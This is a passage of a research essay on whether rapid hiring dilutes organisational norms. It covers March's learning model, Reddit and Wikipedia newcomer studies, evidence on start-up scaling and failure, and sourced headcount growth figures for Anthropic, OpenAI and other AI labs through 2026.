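Departures can also strengthen a culture if the people who fit worst leave. In an article about mergers, Stanford GSB (2006) reported that one of the model's harsher implications is that a company could encourage employees to leave by making them aware that they don't fit in. Carroll warned managers to treat this finding with caution because it depends on specific assumptions in a theoretical model. The same warning applies to the stability results, since a simulation can show that rapid growth and a stable culture are compatible but not how often real companies achieve both.

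### What newcomers can teach

The norms discussed so far were worth keeping, but some of an organisation's beliefs are wrong, and newcomers who haven't yet absorbed them may be the only people able to notice. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) modelled an organisation that learns from its members while they learn from it.

The world in March's model consists of 30 statements, each either true or false. Each of the organisation's 50 members starts with a randomly assigned view of each statement, which can be belief, disbelief or no view. The organisation also has a "code", the official beliefs that it teaches, which starts with no view on any statement. Nobody can check directly whether a statement is true.

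- Members learn from the code. Where the code has a view and a member's belief differs from it, she adopts the code's view with probability p₁, which measures how fast socialisation works.
- The code learns from its best-informed members, meaning those who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of them disagree with the code about a fact than agree with it, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where p₂ measures how readily it learns.

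For example, if p₂ is 0.5, the code has a 50% chance of changing when k is 1 and an 87.5% chance when k is 3.

Over time, everyone comes to agree with the code, and learning stops. The organisation's final knowledge is highest when the code learns quickly and the members learn slowly, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. When members learn quickly (p₁ = 0.9), a belief that conflicts with an unchanging code has a 1% chance of surviving two rounds. When they learn slowly (p₁ = 0.1), the chance is 81%, so the code has much longer to adopt the belief if it is correct.

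March then let people leave at random and replaced them with recruits with random beliefs. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, so more turnover always lowered the average member's knowledge. But where socialisation was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, because some recruits happened to be right about something everyone else had wrong. Turnover only did harm when socialisation was slow, because the members' beliefs were already diverse enough.

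Turnover was most useful when the facts changed over time. In one version of March's model, each fact had a 2% chance of flipping every round. With no turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while, then declined until it was no better than guessing, because everyone agreed and nobody noticed that the facts had changed. With 10% turnover per round, the code stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the model, likewise found that a low level of turnover helps and makes up for socialising people too fast.

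March's model supports a small, steady inflow of newcomers more clearly than a large, sudden one, and it doesn't show that a company benefits from tripling its staff. March kept the organisation at 50 people throughout, so recruits replaced veterans instead of joining them. A round also has no fixed length, so 10% turnover per round isn't the same as 10% a year.

It does, however, show a disadvantage of hiring for fit. March pointed out that recruits whose beliefs are close to the code contribute much less, so selective hiring protects a culture from dilution but also slows the correction of its mistakes. The best compromise may depend on the kind of norm. An employer should want to hear from a recruit who doubts that customers prefer phone calls, because she may be right, but it gains no useful diversity from one who sees no harm in faking a safety record. Having many recruits also doesn't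 guarantee that a company will learn from them. The model automatically identifies people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code, whereas managers in a hurry may not ask recruits what they think.

### Forums that grew suddenly

Online communities let researchers study real newcomers, in far larger numbers than laboratory experiments do. The traditional story about these communities is pessimistic. On Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, a batch of university students arrived each September, broke the rules for a few weeks, and learned them from the regulars. From 1993, commercial internet services brought in newcomers all year round, and the regulars complained of an "Eternal September".

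Researchers could later check the story on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separate forums. Reddit showed a default set of forums to all its users, and whenever it added a forum to the set, that forum received a sudden influx of people who hadn't sought it out.

NoSleep is a forum where people post horror stories and readers respond as though every story were true. A large group of newcomers who challenged the stories could easily spoil it. In *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed participants about a massive, sudden and sustained increase in membership, and concluded that the forum had come through it without a major incident. They credited active, well-organised moderators, a sense of community that led ordinary members to help enforce the rules, and software that limited the damage from people who broke them.

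Interviews are useful for learning how a community coped, but they are weak evidence that it did, because people who hated the new NoSleep may have left before anyone could interview them. Studying one forum also can't show which of the three features mattered.

In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) used over 45 million comments to check whether behaviour changed in ten forums after Reddit added them to its default set. Upvotes, which users give to posts they like, dipped at first but soon recovered to their earlier level or higher. Complaints about low-quality posts didn't become more frequent, and the forums' language didn't become more like that of the rest of Reddit. Strong moderation helped keep upvotes common and complaints rare. Members did, however, concentrate their activity on a smaller proportion of the posts.

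Upvotes alone would be weak evidence, because the newcomers vote too. If they preferred easy jokes to careful answers, the jokes would get plenty of upvotes and the forum would appear to be thriving. Complaints are weak evidence too, since the people most likely to complain may leave. The language result is stronger evidence, because if the forums had simply filled up with people who behaved as they did elsewhere on Reddit, the forums' language should have moved towards the site's average, and it didn't.

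The concentration of attention resembles something that happens in growing companies. Members can read nearly everything in a forum of a few hundred people, but once it reaches a million they read what is already popular. This problem comes mostly from size, and it would have arrived eventually however slowly the forum had grown.

The forums that kept their norms shared some advantages. A newcomer could read old posts and their replies before writing anything, which made her more like Weber's informed players than his uninformed ones. Rule-breaking was also visible. On NoSleep, members could report it, and a moderator could remove it before many others copied it. A few moderators with suitable software could therefore police a very large number of newcomers. Many newcomers to a forum also only read, so new people probably make up a much smaller share of those who write than the membership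 figures suggest.

The sample also has some survivorship bias, because Reddit presumably favored forums that were already popular and well run when choosing which to show all its users. The results are good evidence that a healthy forum can absorb a surge of newcomers, but they don't show how a badly moderated one would fare.

### How Wikipedia's defences drove newcomers away

Wikipedia also kept its standards through very rapid growth, but doing so did it serious harm. The number of active editors grew exponentially until about 2007 and then went into a long decline. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) traced much of the decline to the measures the community had taken to protect quality during the boom.

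Volunteers had built software that helped experienced editors find and quickly undo bad changes. This was a reasonable response to a flood of edits, some of which were vandalism. But the tools also rejected contributions from well-meaning newcomers who hadn't yet learned the rules. *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (Governance Across Borders, 2013) summarises the findings that the proportion of desirable newcomers had not changed since 2006, but other editors undid their work more often and fewer of them stayed.

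A small drop in the share of newcomers who stay can shrink a community quickly. Suppose a project has 100 regular editors and loses 20 of them a year, while 1,000 newcomers try it out. If 2% of the newcomers stay, the project keeps its size. If stricter checks reduce that share to 1%, the project has 10% fewer regulars after the first year, even though just as many people want to join.

Halfaker and colleagues also found that Wikipedia's written norms had become hard to change through its formal process, especially when newcomers proposed the changes. In March's terms, the code had almost stopped learning. The much larger number of people who joined later worked under rules written when the project was small.

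Wikipedia had much the same protections as NoSleep, including committed regulars, visible breaches of the norms and software that scaled. These were enough to preserve the norms on NoSleep and largely preserved them on Wikipedia, but they didn't ensure that newcomers would become regulars. A forum may manage with relatively few writers and many readers, whereas an encyclopedia needs a steady supply of people to maintain its articles. A community can remove a bad contribution without discouraging the contributor, for example by explaining the rule and inviting her to try again. But undoing an edit takes one click, while explaining the rule takes an experienced person's time, which a rapidly growing community lacks.

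Growth isn't to blame for the whole decline. Halfaker and colleagues present evidence that the tools and rules contributed, but a maturing encyclopedia also has fewer obvious articles left to write, which gives newcomers less to do. The number of newcomers had stopped growing by 2007, but the habit of rejecting their work continued for years afterwards. This lasting harm from fast growth differs from dilution, because the group kept its norms but lost its ability to bring in new people.

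### How employees differ from students and volunteers

Weber's students couldn't discuss their choices, had no boss, and played for less than a dollar a round. A company can pay people for their own effort, tell them what it expects, and dismiss anyone who keeps making little effort. These differences should make norms sturdier at work than in the game. But talking may help less than expected, since Weber notes that large groups often fail to coordinate even when players can communicate. The game is most relevant where one person's lapse undoes everyone else's care, as when a single employee gives a password to an intruder. It has little bearing on norms where each person's effort counts separately.

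New employees should start closer to a group's norms than new forum members do, because companies interview people and check their references, while anyone can join Reddit in a minute. This holds provided the company keeps those checks when it is in a hurry. Employees also have a stronger reason to conform because they have a salary to lose. But they conform to whatever their own manager rewards, and if a manager tells his team to ignore a rule, a paid recruit may find it harder to refuse than a volunteer who can log off.

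Norms are easier to enforce on NoSleep than in a company because every comment is public and a moderator can delete one in seconds. Only a few colleagues see most of what an employee does, so a bad habit can spread through a team for months before anyone outside notices. Dismissing an employee is also slower and more unpleasant than deleting a comment, and managers who are desperate for staff will put it off. Companies do have records that could make norms more visible. *Enculturation Trajectories*, for instance, analysed the language that employees of a midsized technology firm used with one another to track how they adapted to its culture. Researchers could apply the same method to a company before, during and after a burst of hiring. This would be a far more direct test of whether rapid hiring dilutes a company's norms than studying a forum.

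Forums and companies also differ in who corrects newcomers. NoSleep could take in a huge number of readers while largely the same people moderated it. A company that triples its staff needs many more managers, and if it promotes from within, some of them will have joined the year before. They will teach the next hires what they have learned, including anything they have misunderstood.

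## Do fast-growing companies fail more often?

Governments and banks record when companies close, so researchers can compare the survival of thousands or even millions of companies that grew at different rates. There are no such records of managers teaching recruits the wrong habits. Closure data misses a lot of damage; Zenefits, for example, was still trading when regulators fined it. But if fast hiring often does severe damage, it should cause some companies to close.

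Companies that grow generally survive better than companies that don't, but start-ups that begin scaling very early fail more often than others. Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from treating early, ordinary and extreme growth as the same thing.

### Scaling in the first year

Hoffman and Yeh's book made Lee and Kim, two management professors at Wharton, curious about when start-ups should scale. In *When do startups scale?* (2024), they define scaling as committing resources to carry out the core business idea and win more customers. Companies don't announce when they start scaling, so Lee and Kim looked for each one's first advertisement for a manager or salesperson, using 6.3 million job advertisements from more than 38,000 American start-ups founded after 2010.

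According to Knowledge at Wharton, the average start-up began scaling after four years, and those that began within 6 to 12 months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. If 10 in every 100 other start-ups failed over some period, 12 to 14 early scalers in every 100 would. Lee and Kim found no sign that early scalers made up for this by being bought or going public more often.

The data also covered each start-up's founding year, venture funding and patents, so researchers can compare early scalers with later ones of similar age and funding. This accounts for the most obvious differences, but researchers can't tell from the data whether the founders were rash or the idea was poor to begin with. Job advertisements also miss people hired through friends, which is how many young companies recruit.

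Lee and Kim describe a trade-off. Scaling early gives competitors less time to copy a start-up, but it may commit the company to an idea that doesn't work. Their further analyses suggest that the risk of committing to a bad idea is usually bigger. Early scalers were also much less likely to use A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Lee thinks founders mistake a little early demand for proof, then hire salespeople to sell a product they should still be changing.

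A lack of testing may not explain why early scalers fail more, though. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, found that companies using A/B tests got more page views and introduced more new features. Among these companies, the younger ones failed faster, while the older ones were more likely to scale. Failing faster can save founders from working for years on a hopeless idea, but it also means a young company that skips tests may stay open longer.

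Lee and Kim were most surprised to find that the link between early scaling and failure was especially strong for platforms, companies such as Uber that connect two groups of users. Network effects are supposed to make early scaling most worthwhile for these companies. Lee allows for exceptions, such as a market where a company can compete only by monopolising it, but he doubts that many businesses are in that position. He adds that Uber and the delivery company DoorDash took more than ten years to make a profit, and that they survived partly because low interest rates made investors' money cheap.

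These findings count against the idea that scaling early is generally wise, but they don't refute the bet that Hoffman and Yeh recommend. In the invented example earlier, the fast company failed more often but was still the better investment, because first place was worth much more than second. A count of successful exits treats a $20 million sale and an IPO at a $20 billion valuation as equal. Researchers would have to add up what the companies were worth to find out whether early scaling pays on average.

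The study also measures when companies start to scale, not how fast they hire, so a company that waits four years and then triples its staff every year counts as a late scaler. Lee and Kim's evidence is therefore about starting later, whatever the pace afterwards, although Knowledge at Wharton sums up the lesson as "slow and steady". One of their examples of success, the online pharmacy PillPack, experimented for about three years, began hiring heavily in 2016, and sold itself to Amazon in 2018.

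Their advice is also closer to Hoffman's than the headlines suggest. In a summary by the Strategic Management Society, they tell founders to start hiring once confident of product-market fit, meaning enough customers want what the company sells. Hoffman usually recommends blitzscaling only after that point.

### The claim that 74% fail by scaling too soon

Founders repeat a far more dramatic figure, that 74% of high-growth internet start-ups fail because of premature scaling. It comes from *Why startups fail*, a 2011 report by the research company Startup Genome. Scholars still cite the report, for example in *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (Tidhar, Hallen and Eisenhardt, 2025).

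Startup Genome drew on about 3,200 technology start-ups, whose founders supplied much of the information. Founders who volunteer for a survey aren't a random sample, and those whose companies have closed are the least likely to take part, so the data are a poor basis for claims about how many start-ups fail, or why.

Startup Genome's definition of premature scaling is a bigger problem. It called scaling premature when a company's team, product, spending or fundraising had run ahead of its customers, which covers much more than hiring. The definition also makes the claim partly circular, because nearly every failing start-up has fewer customers than its spending requires. If two companies each hire ten salespeople in the same month and customers arrive at only one, only the other will seem to have scaled prematurely. Lee and Kim avoid this circularity by using a date, which stays the same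 whatever happens to the company later.

The wording of the 74% claim is also ambiguous. Its literal meaning is that 74 of every 100 such start-ups fail because of premature scaling, which leaves only 26 that succeed or fail for any other reason. If it means that 74% of the failures had scaled prematurely, it can't be interpreted without the same figure for survivors. If 70% of survivors had also scaled prematurely, premature scaling would explain almost nothing about why the others failed.

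Lee and Kim's results allow a rough check of Startup Genome's 74% figure. Suppose that every start-up scaled early and that this raised the risk of failure by 40%, the top of their range. Of every 140 failures, 100 would have happened anyway, so early scaling would account for 29% of them. Since most start-ups don't scale in their first year, the true share must be much lower. Startup Genome uses a broader definition, which may explain some of the gap, but 74% isn't a credible estimate of how many companies fail because they hired too soon.

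### Ordinary growth and survival

Most small companies that close haven't grown too fast. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2013), in *Growth paths and survival chances*, followed 6,247 British start-ups that began trading in the same quarter of 2004. They found that a company's past growth affected its later chances of survival, even among companies of similar size.

In the working paper behind that article, Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2011) used data from Barclays Bank accounts to sort companies each year by whether their sales growth was above or below the median. Among companies that had survived five years, 26.4% of those with four below-median years closed in the sixth, compared with 5.6% of those with four above-median years.

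Coad and colleagues compare a new company to a gambler who gains chips in good years, loses them in bad years, and must leave when they run out. In this account, growth protects a company by building a reserve, even if the growth was partly luck. Four years of above- or below-median growth can occur in 16 different orders, and each order occurred in 5.2% to 7.6% of companies. Coin tosses would produce each order 6.25% of the time, so one good year did little to predict the next.

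These were tiny businesses, with median first-year sales of £39,276, and the study measured growth in sales, not staff. The median company's sales fell by about 6% in its fifth year, so a company whose sales fell by only 5% counted as having above-median growth. The results clearly show that prolonged weak sales are dangerous, but they provide almost no evidence about what happens to a company that triples its staff.

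The best evidence on whether fast-growing companies fail more often comes from the Netherlands. In *Is there a risk of growing fast?*, Zhou and van der Zwan used the national business register from 1999 to 2012, with almost 5.8 million yearly observations of firms at least four years old. They measured growth from hiring, not acquisitions, and checked whether each firm closed in the following year. On average, 6.9% of firms closed.

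A smooth curve through their data is U-shaped. The closure rate is highest among firms that shrank sharply, falls to a minimum at growth of 37% a year over three years, and then rises again. For growth in a single year, the minimum is at 63%. But the many shrinking firms largely determine the shape of the curve, so the estimates for separate bands of growth are more informative. The table converts these estimates into odds of closing relative to firms whose headcount stayed level or fell by less than 10%.

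| Headcount growth rate | Kept up on average for three years | In a single year |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 16% lower | 35% lower |
| 20–30% | 13% higher | 27% lower |
| 60–70% | 64% higher | 16% lower |
| 90–100% | 67% higher | 13% higher |
| 100–150% | 77% higher | about the same |
| 150–200% | 86% higher | about the same |

A firm that roughly doubled in one year was about as likely to survive as a firm that did not grow. A firm that doubled every year for three years, growing eightfold, had a noticeably higher risk of closing. A 77% increase in the odds would raise an ordinary firm's chance of closing from 7% to about 12%. Edith Penrose's theory would predict this difference, because managers can catch up after one burst of hiring but not if another follows immediately.

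These numbers may not apply to large companies. Firms with fewer than ten employees made up 94% of the observations, and those with 250 or more made up 0.17%. The study also included self-employed people, for whom hiring one employee counts as 100% growth. Among firms with at least ten employees, the rise in closures at high growth rates sometimes disappeared. Zhou and van der Zwan also left out growth above 200% a year, so the study doesn't cover companies that more than tripled in size in a year.

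The result also depends on how the study allowed for size. Its main analysis compares firms that ended up the same size. Growth makes a firm bigger, and bigger firms close less often, so this comparison removes one of the main benefits of growth. Among firms that started at the same size, the safest growth rate was higher, at about 59% a year over three years and 92% in a single year. This second comparison is closer to a founder's choice, because she knows her company's current size and has to decide how fast to expand it.

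Earlier reports from the same group of researchers found less risk in fast growth. *The risk of growing fast*, by de Kok, Zhou and Hartog, found that survival began to suffer only at very high growth rates, and that for most firms faster growth went with better survival. *Is there a risk of growing fast?*, by Hartog, Zhou and colleagues, found that firms that shrank faster closed more often, but that among growing firms the growth rate made no difference. Studies of one country thus reached different answers using different years and methods. If fast hiring regularly caused small firms to fail, these studies would probably have agreed.

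### Whether profit should come first

Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, followed firms with high profitability but low growth and firms with high growth but low profitability. The profitable firms were much more likely to later achieve both high growth and high profitability, while the fast-growing firms more often ended up with low growth and low profitability.

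The finding has held up unusually well. The original data covered Australia and Sweden. A later replication used data on 650,000 small and medium-sized European firms, and Davidsson (2022), in *Tillväxt + Lönsamhet*, reports that it found the same result in each of 28 countries. FORRT's *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, an entry in an atlas of replications, adds that the pattern lasted over a longer period than the original study covered.

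But the pattern could appear even if growth did no harm. Suppose that 80% of profitable firms are still profitable in the next period, while only 20% of unprofitable firms have become profitable. Suppose also that growth is a coin toss, as it nearly was among the British start-ups. Then 40% of the profitable slow growers will be both profitable and fast-growing in the next period (0.8 × 0.5), compared with 10% of the unprofitable fast growers (0.2 × 0.5). Conversely, 10% of the first group and 40% of the second will be unprofitable and slow-growing. The profitable firms do better in this example only because they started out profitable, and profitability tends to last.

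The advice can still be right. A company that loses $5 on every order loses $5,000 on a thousand orders and $500,000 on a hundred thousand, unless its cost per order falls as it grows. Tidhar, Hallen and Eisenhardt followed six well-funded online fashion companies, in three pairs with different business models, for about a decade. In each pair, one company grew into a mature firm and the other didn't. The successful companies deliberately delayed growth while they worked out how to make money on each sale. *Startups Best Off Building Business, Not Chasing Buzz*, from the Foster School of Business, presents this as a challenge to the belief that early, much-publicised growth signals long-term potential.

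Six companies are too few to show how often this approach works, and the researchers knew which ones had succeeded when they looked for differences. The cases are better evidence that a company can delay early on and still achieve exceptional growth later. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* and Lee and Kim's study both support waiting until the business works, but neither gives much reason to hire slowly after that.

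### How the same data can point either way

In all of these studies, the companies chose how fast to grow, or their customers and investors chose for them. The most obvious difficulty in comparing these companies is that good ones attract both customers and recruits. The example below uses 2,000 invented start-ups, half of which hired fast.

| | Hired fast | Hired slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand for the product | 160 of 800 failed (20%) | 20 of 200 failed (10%) |
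| Weak demand for the product | 120 of 200 failed (60%) | 400 of 800 failed (50%) |
| All start-ups | 280 of 1,000 failed (28%) | 420 of 1,000 failed (42%) |

In every row except the bottom one, the fast-hiring companies failed more often, by ten percentage points. In the bottom row, which combines all the companies, they failed a third less often, but only because most of them had a product that people wanted.

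If each company's demand was already strong or weak before the hiring began, then fast hiring is harmful and the bottom row is misleading. But if many of the fast companies started with weak demand, and their new salespeople and engineers made it strong, then separating the companies by demand hides the main benefit of hiring, and the bottom row is the better guide. The numbers are identical in both cases, so a researcher has to know whether the demand or the hiring came first.

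Investors' money creates a similar problem. It pays for hiring and helps a company survive setbacks, which should make fast growers look safer. But investors may also seek out risky ideas and press founders to hurry. Lee says his investors told him to outpace his competitors, and that following their advice led to his start-up's failure. Suppose that risky ideas fail half the time and safe ones a tenth of the time, however fast the company hires. If 80% of fast hirers and 20% of slow hirers have risky ideas, then 42% of the fast hirers will fail and 18% of the slow ones, which makes fast hiring look dangerous even though it has no effect.

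Competition could also distort Lee and Kim's results. They found that start-ups entering a market with no existing competitors tended to scale later. Early scalers were therefore more likely to face established competitors, which may have put some of them out of business no matter when they hired their first salesperson.

Low growth can also be a symptom of a company's troubles rather than their cause. A company in trouble stops hiring and loses staff before it closes, so the figures show low growth followed by failure. Coad and Kato (2019), in *Growth paths and routes to exit*, call this decline before closure the "shadow of death". The British start-ups fit this pattern. Those with two good years followed by two bad ones had a 26.6% chance of closing in the next year, compared with 9.0% for those with the bad years first. Zhou and van der Zwan reduced the problem by leaving out growth in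 the year a firm closed, but some companies start declining earlier.

Comparisons of early and late scalers can also mislead because a company must survive long enough to hire. A start-up that first advertises for a salesperson in its fourth year has already survived three years, so late scalers will appear more likely to survive than early ones even if waiting did not help them. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing early scalers only with companies that were still operating at the same age. The same bias can make growth appear to protect companies from failure. Coad and colleagues cite a 1989 study of new businesses with one to four employees, in which 26% of those that never added a worker survived six years, compared with 65% of those that added just one. The extra worker is very unlikely to have caused most of that difference, since many of the businesses that closed in their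 first year or two never had time to hire one.

The most convincing way round these problems is to find an event that changes a company's staff for reasons unrelated to its prospects. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (2024), by Kim and three colleagues, uses the premature deaths of employees. When a start-up lost someone who had joined in its first year, its revenue and employment suffered for at least ten years, while the loss of a later recruit caused only a small, temporary decline. This suggests that the earliest employees hold knowledge that a company can't easily replace, as Penrose argued about experienced managers. A comparable test of hiring speed would need an event that delayed recruitment at some companies but not others, such as a visa lottery that decided which of them could bring in their foreign recruits that year.

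## How fast have the frontier AI labs grown since 2022?

Anthropic employed 85 people at the start of 2023 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, roughly 62 times as many. OpenAI grew from 375 people in February 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026, a twelvefold increase. The studies of business failure cover hardly any companies this large that grew this fast.

### Anthropic

Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A headcount from a registration filing is more reliable than one from a journalist's unnamed source, because a company that sells shares to the American public is liable for false statements in the filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives Anthropic's headcount for September 2026, taken from that filing, and for the end of 2024.

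Earlier counts are less formal. Anthropic described itself as a team of around 40 people in a funding announcement, which SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates to 29 April 2022. The technology news site The Information reported both 2023 figures, and Garfinkle's *How Anthropic grew—and what the $183 billion giant faces next* (2025) gives a figure for December 2025.

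| Date | Employees | Annual growth rate since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | about 40 | – | Anthropic, company statement |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | about 200% | The Information, press report |
| Late 2023 | about 300 | about 250% | The Information, press report |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | about 210% | EconoTimes, press report on the filing |
| Early December 2025 | about 2,300 | about 160% | Garfinkle, press report |
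| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | about 175% | EconoTimes, press report on the filing |

To turn two counts into an annual rate, divide the later by the earlier, raise the result to the power of one over the number of years between them, and subtract one. From the end of 2024 to 30 September 2026, Anthropic's staff multiplied by 5.64 in 1.75 years:

5.64^(1/1.75) − 1 = 1.69, or 169% a year

Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, because the same percentage requires more recruits. Anthropic's rate has fallen only a little since 2023. Between December 2025 and September 2026 it added about 3,000 people net of departures, or about ten a day.

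Anthropic's headcount for late 2023 is the least certain number in the table. Garfinkle puts it at around 500, which would mean the company grew by about 490% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. A lower figure of about 300 has more support. Contrary Research reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, before it deliberately slowed its hiring. Either way, growth over the two years averaged about 230% a year.

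A headcount can also go out of date quickly. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated on 18 May 2026, gives about 3,000 employees. If Anthropic grew steadily between the counts in the table, it passed 3,000 in early March and had about 3,600 employees by mid-May. At this pace, a two-month-old figure can be a sixth too low.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so its figures come from the press and from people who worked there. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, put its staff at around 300 shortly after the chatbot's launch in November 2022. Within weeks, The Information reported 375 full-time employees. The difference may reflect rounding, an older count or rapid hiring.

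The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI and wrote about it after leaving. A report on retention bonuses offers some support for the 2025 figure. According to SQ Magazine, nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the workforce, received bonuses before the launch of GPT-5 in summer 2025, which implies a workforce of roughly 3,000. The 2026 figures come from a Financial Times report, cited by Fortune (2026), that relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of OpenAI's plans.

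| Date | Employees | Annual growth rate since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | about 300 | – | Kahn, press report |
| February 2023 | 375 | too close together to calculate | The Information, press report |
| November 2023 | 770 | about 160% | The Information, press report |
| Mid-2024 | a little over 1,000 | about 60% | French-Owen, former employee |
| Mid-2025 | over 3,000 | about 200% | French-Owen, former employee |
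| March 2026 | about 4,500 | about 70% | Fortune, press report |
| End of 2026 (planned) | about 8,000 | about 110% | Fortune, press report |

OpenAI's growth looks much more erratic than Anthropic's, but some of the difference may come from combining rough counts by different people. If "a little over 1,000" meant 1,200, headcount grew about 150% in the following year, not 200%, and grew faster in the preceding months than the table shows. The average growth rate from November 2023 to March 2026, about 115% a year, depends less on any one recollection.

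OpenAI would have to hire about 12 people a day to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. That figure is the 3,500 extra people divided by the days left in the year. It is equivalent to about 17 hires each working day, not counting replacements for people who leave.

It is unclear whether OpenAI is on course to meet its headcount target. The jobs site TrueUp listed 7,000 people there in mid-2026, but with steady growth towards the target OpenAI would have had fewer than 6,000 by the end of July. Either OpenAI was hiring well ahead of its plan or TrueUp counted people the Financial Times did not. The March figure is the latest with a reasonably clear origin.

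### Smaller labs, and labs inside bigger companies

Cohere and Synthesia roughly doubled their staff in 2023, while some other AI companies tripled theirs. The Information reported that Cohere, a smaller developer of language models, grew from 150 people in January to 275 late in the year, or roughly 85%. Synthesia, which makes software for generating videos, grew from 139 to 300. It ended the year with about as many employees as Anthropic, although it had raised $156 million and Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion.

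Google DeepMind, Meta's AI groups and xAI can't be compared in the same table because they lack separate, comparable headcounts. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta report only company-wide totals, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, where many employees build rockets and satellites.

Reorganisations would distort a growth rate even if good counts existed. Google created Google DeepMind in 2023 by combining the London lab DeepMind with its Google Brain team. On its first day, the new lab was much larger than either predecessor, although it had hired no one. Meta likewise built its Superintelligence Labs in 2025 from existing teams as well as researchers it hired from rivals. Both reorganisations gave people new colleagues and managers, but most of those people already knew how their employer worked.

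### How new the staff are

Past headcounts limit how many of a lab's current employees can have been there for long. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Even if all of them stayed, they made up at most 18% of the 5,300 employees in September 2026, so at least 82% had joined within the previous 21 months. Based on the December 2025 headcount, at most 43% of the September staff had been there ten months earlier, so more than half had joined since then. By comparison, about a fifth of American employees have been in their jobs for a year or less.

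These limits hold at any attrition rate, because departures can only reduce the share of veterans. With steady growth of 169% and 10% attrition, the newcomer-share formula gives a newcomer share of 67%.

At least two-thirds of OpenAI's staff in mid-2025 had been there for less than a year. By March 2026, people who were there in mid-2024 made up at most a quarter of the company. If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees by the end of the year, at least 44% of them will have arrived since March.

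The counts also put an upper limit on average tenure, the time that current employees have been with the company. Assuming steady growth between the counts in the table, Anthropic's past and present employees had worked a total of about 5,200 years there by September 2026. If nobody had ever left, the 5,300 people there at that point would have done all of that work, an average of just under a year each. Some people did leave, so the true average is probably lower.

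The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 15 months per person in March 2026, plus a little for the small staff of its first seven years. Business Chief reports an average of around 16 months for employees in the United States, which is close to this estimate.

A company that triples in size every year has a very low average tenure even if nobody resigns, so an average of one year doesn't mean that most people leave after a year. The staff may also be experienced, since a recruit may have spent ten years doing similar work elsewhere. But she has to learn how this particular lab makes decisions, and few of her colleagues have worked there long.

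### Who is missing from the counts

Some outside estimates differ greatly from the press figures. Revelio Labs, which estimates workforces from online professional profiles and other public data, puts OpenAI at 3,124 people at the end of 2023, about four times the press figure, and at 8,532 in early 2026 (*How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?*). These estimates imply growth of about 56% a year, half the rate in the press reports. For Anthropic, Revelio Labs estimates 1,341 people at the end of 2024, compared with about 940 (*How many employees does Anthropic have?*).

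Such estimates may include contractors, or people who have left without updating their profiles. Overcounting matters most when a company is small, because it inflates the starting point and makes later growth look slower. The headcount in Anthropic's October 2026 filing is therefore a better reference point than a long series of estimates.

Counts of employees have the opposite weakness, because they normally leave out contractors, such as the people AI labs hire through outside firms to write and grade training examples. Contractors can take up employees' time too. When a lab moves its contractors onto the payroll, it appears to grow even though the same people are working there. Acquisitions also raise headcount suddenly, but the people who join together already know one another's work.

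The most important thing missing from headcount figures is what the new people do. A lab might grow in a year from 300 researchers and 100 other staff to 600 researchers and 1,000 others. Its headcount would quadruple, but its research staff would only double. If nobody left, three-quarters of the company would be new, but only half of the researchers would be. The research group could therefore keep most of its habits while the company around it changed completely.

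Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's headline staff count is broken down by type of work. OpenAI's plan for 2026 covers product development, engineering, research and sales, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* also lists specialists who would help business customers use its tools. TrueUp classed 39% of OpenAI's 728 vacancies as software engineering, 12% as business operations and programme management, and 10% as artificial intelligence. Many people who work on AI models have software engineering titles, so the 10% figure understates the share of vacancies in research. Vacancies also show where a company wants more people, not what its current staff do.

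Personnel expenses are not a reliable measure of headcount growth. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses rose by 486% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Revelio Labs estimates that headcount grew by 146% over about the same time. Anthropic attributed the increases in stock and cash compensation to headcount growth, but most of the extra cost was in stock, whose value depends on the company's valuation as well as on how many people receive it.

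### Earlier technology companies

For a fair comparison, the table shows how long each company took, or would have taken, to grow through the same range of sizes, from about 940 employees to 5,300. The times for Google and Facebook assume steady growth between the year-end headcounts in their securities filings. The times for Uber, Amazon and OpenAI come from applying a growth rate from part of each company's history to the whole range.

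| Company | Headcount growth rate | Time from 940 to 5,300 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, at the pace Will Larson described | 300% | 15 months |
| Amazon, average for 1996–1999 | about 270% | 16 months |
| Anthropic, 2024–2026 | 169% | 21 months |
| OpenAI, average from mid-2024 to March 2026 | about 135% | 24 months |
| Google, 2003–2005 | about 100% | 30 months |
| Facebook, 2009–2013 | about 50% | 50 months |

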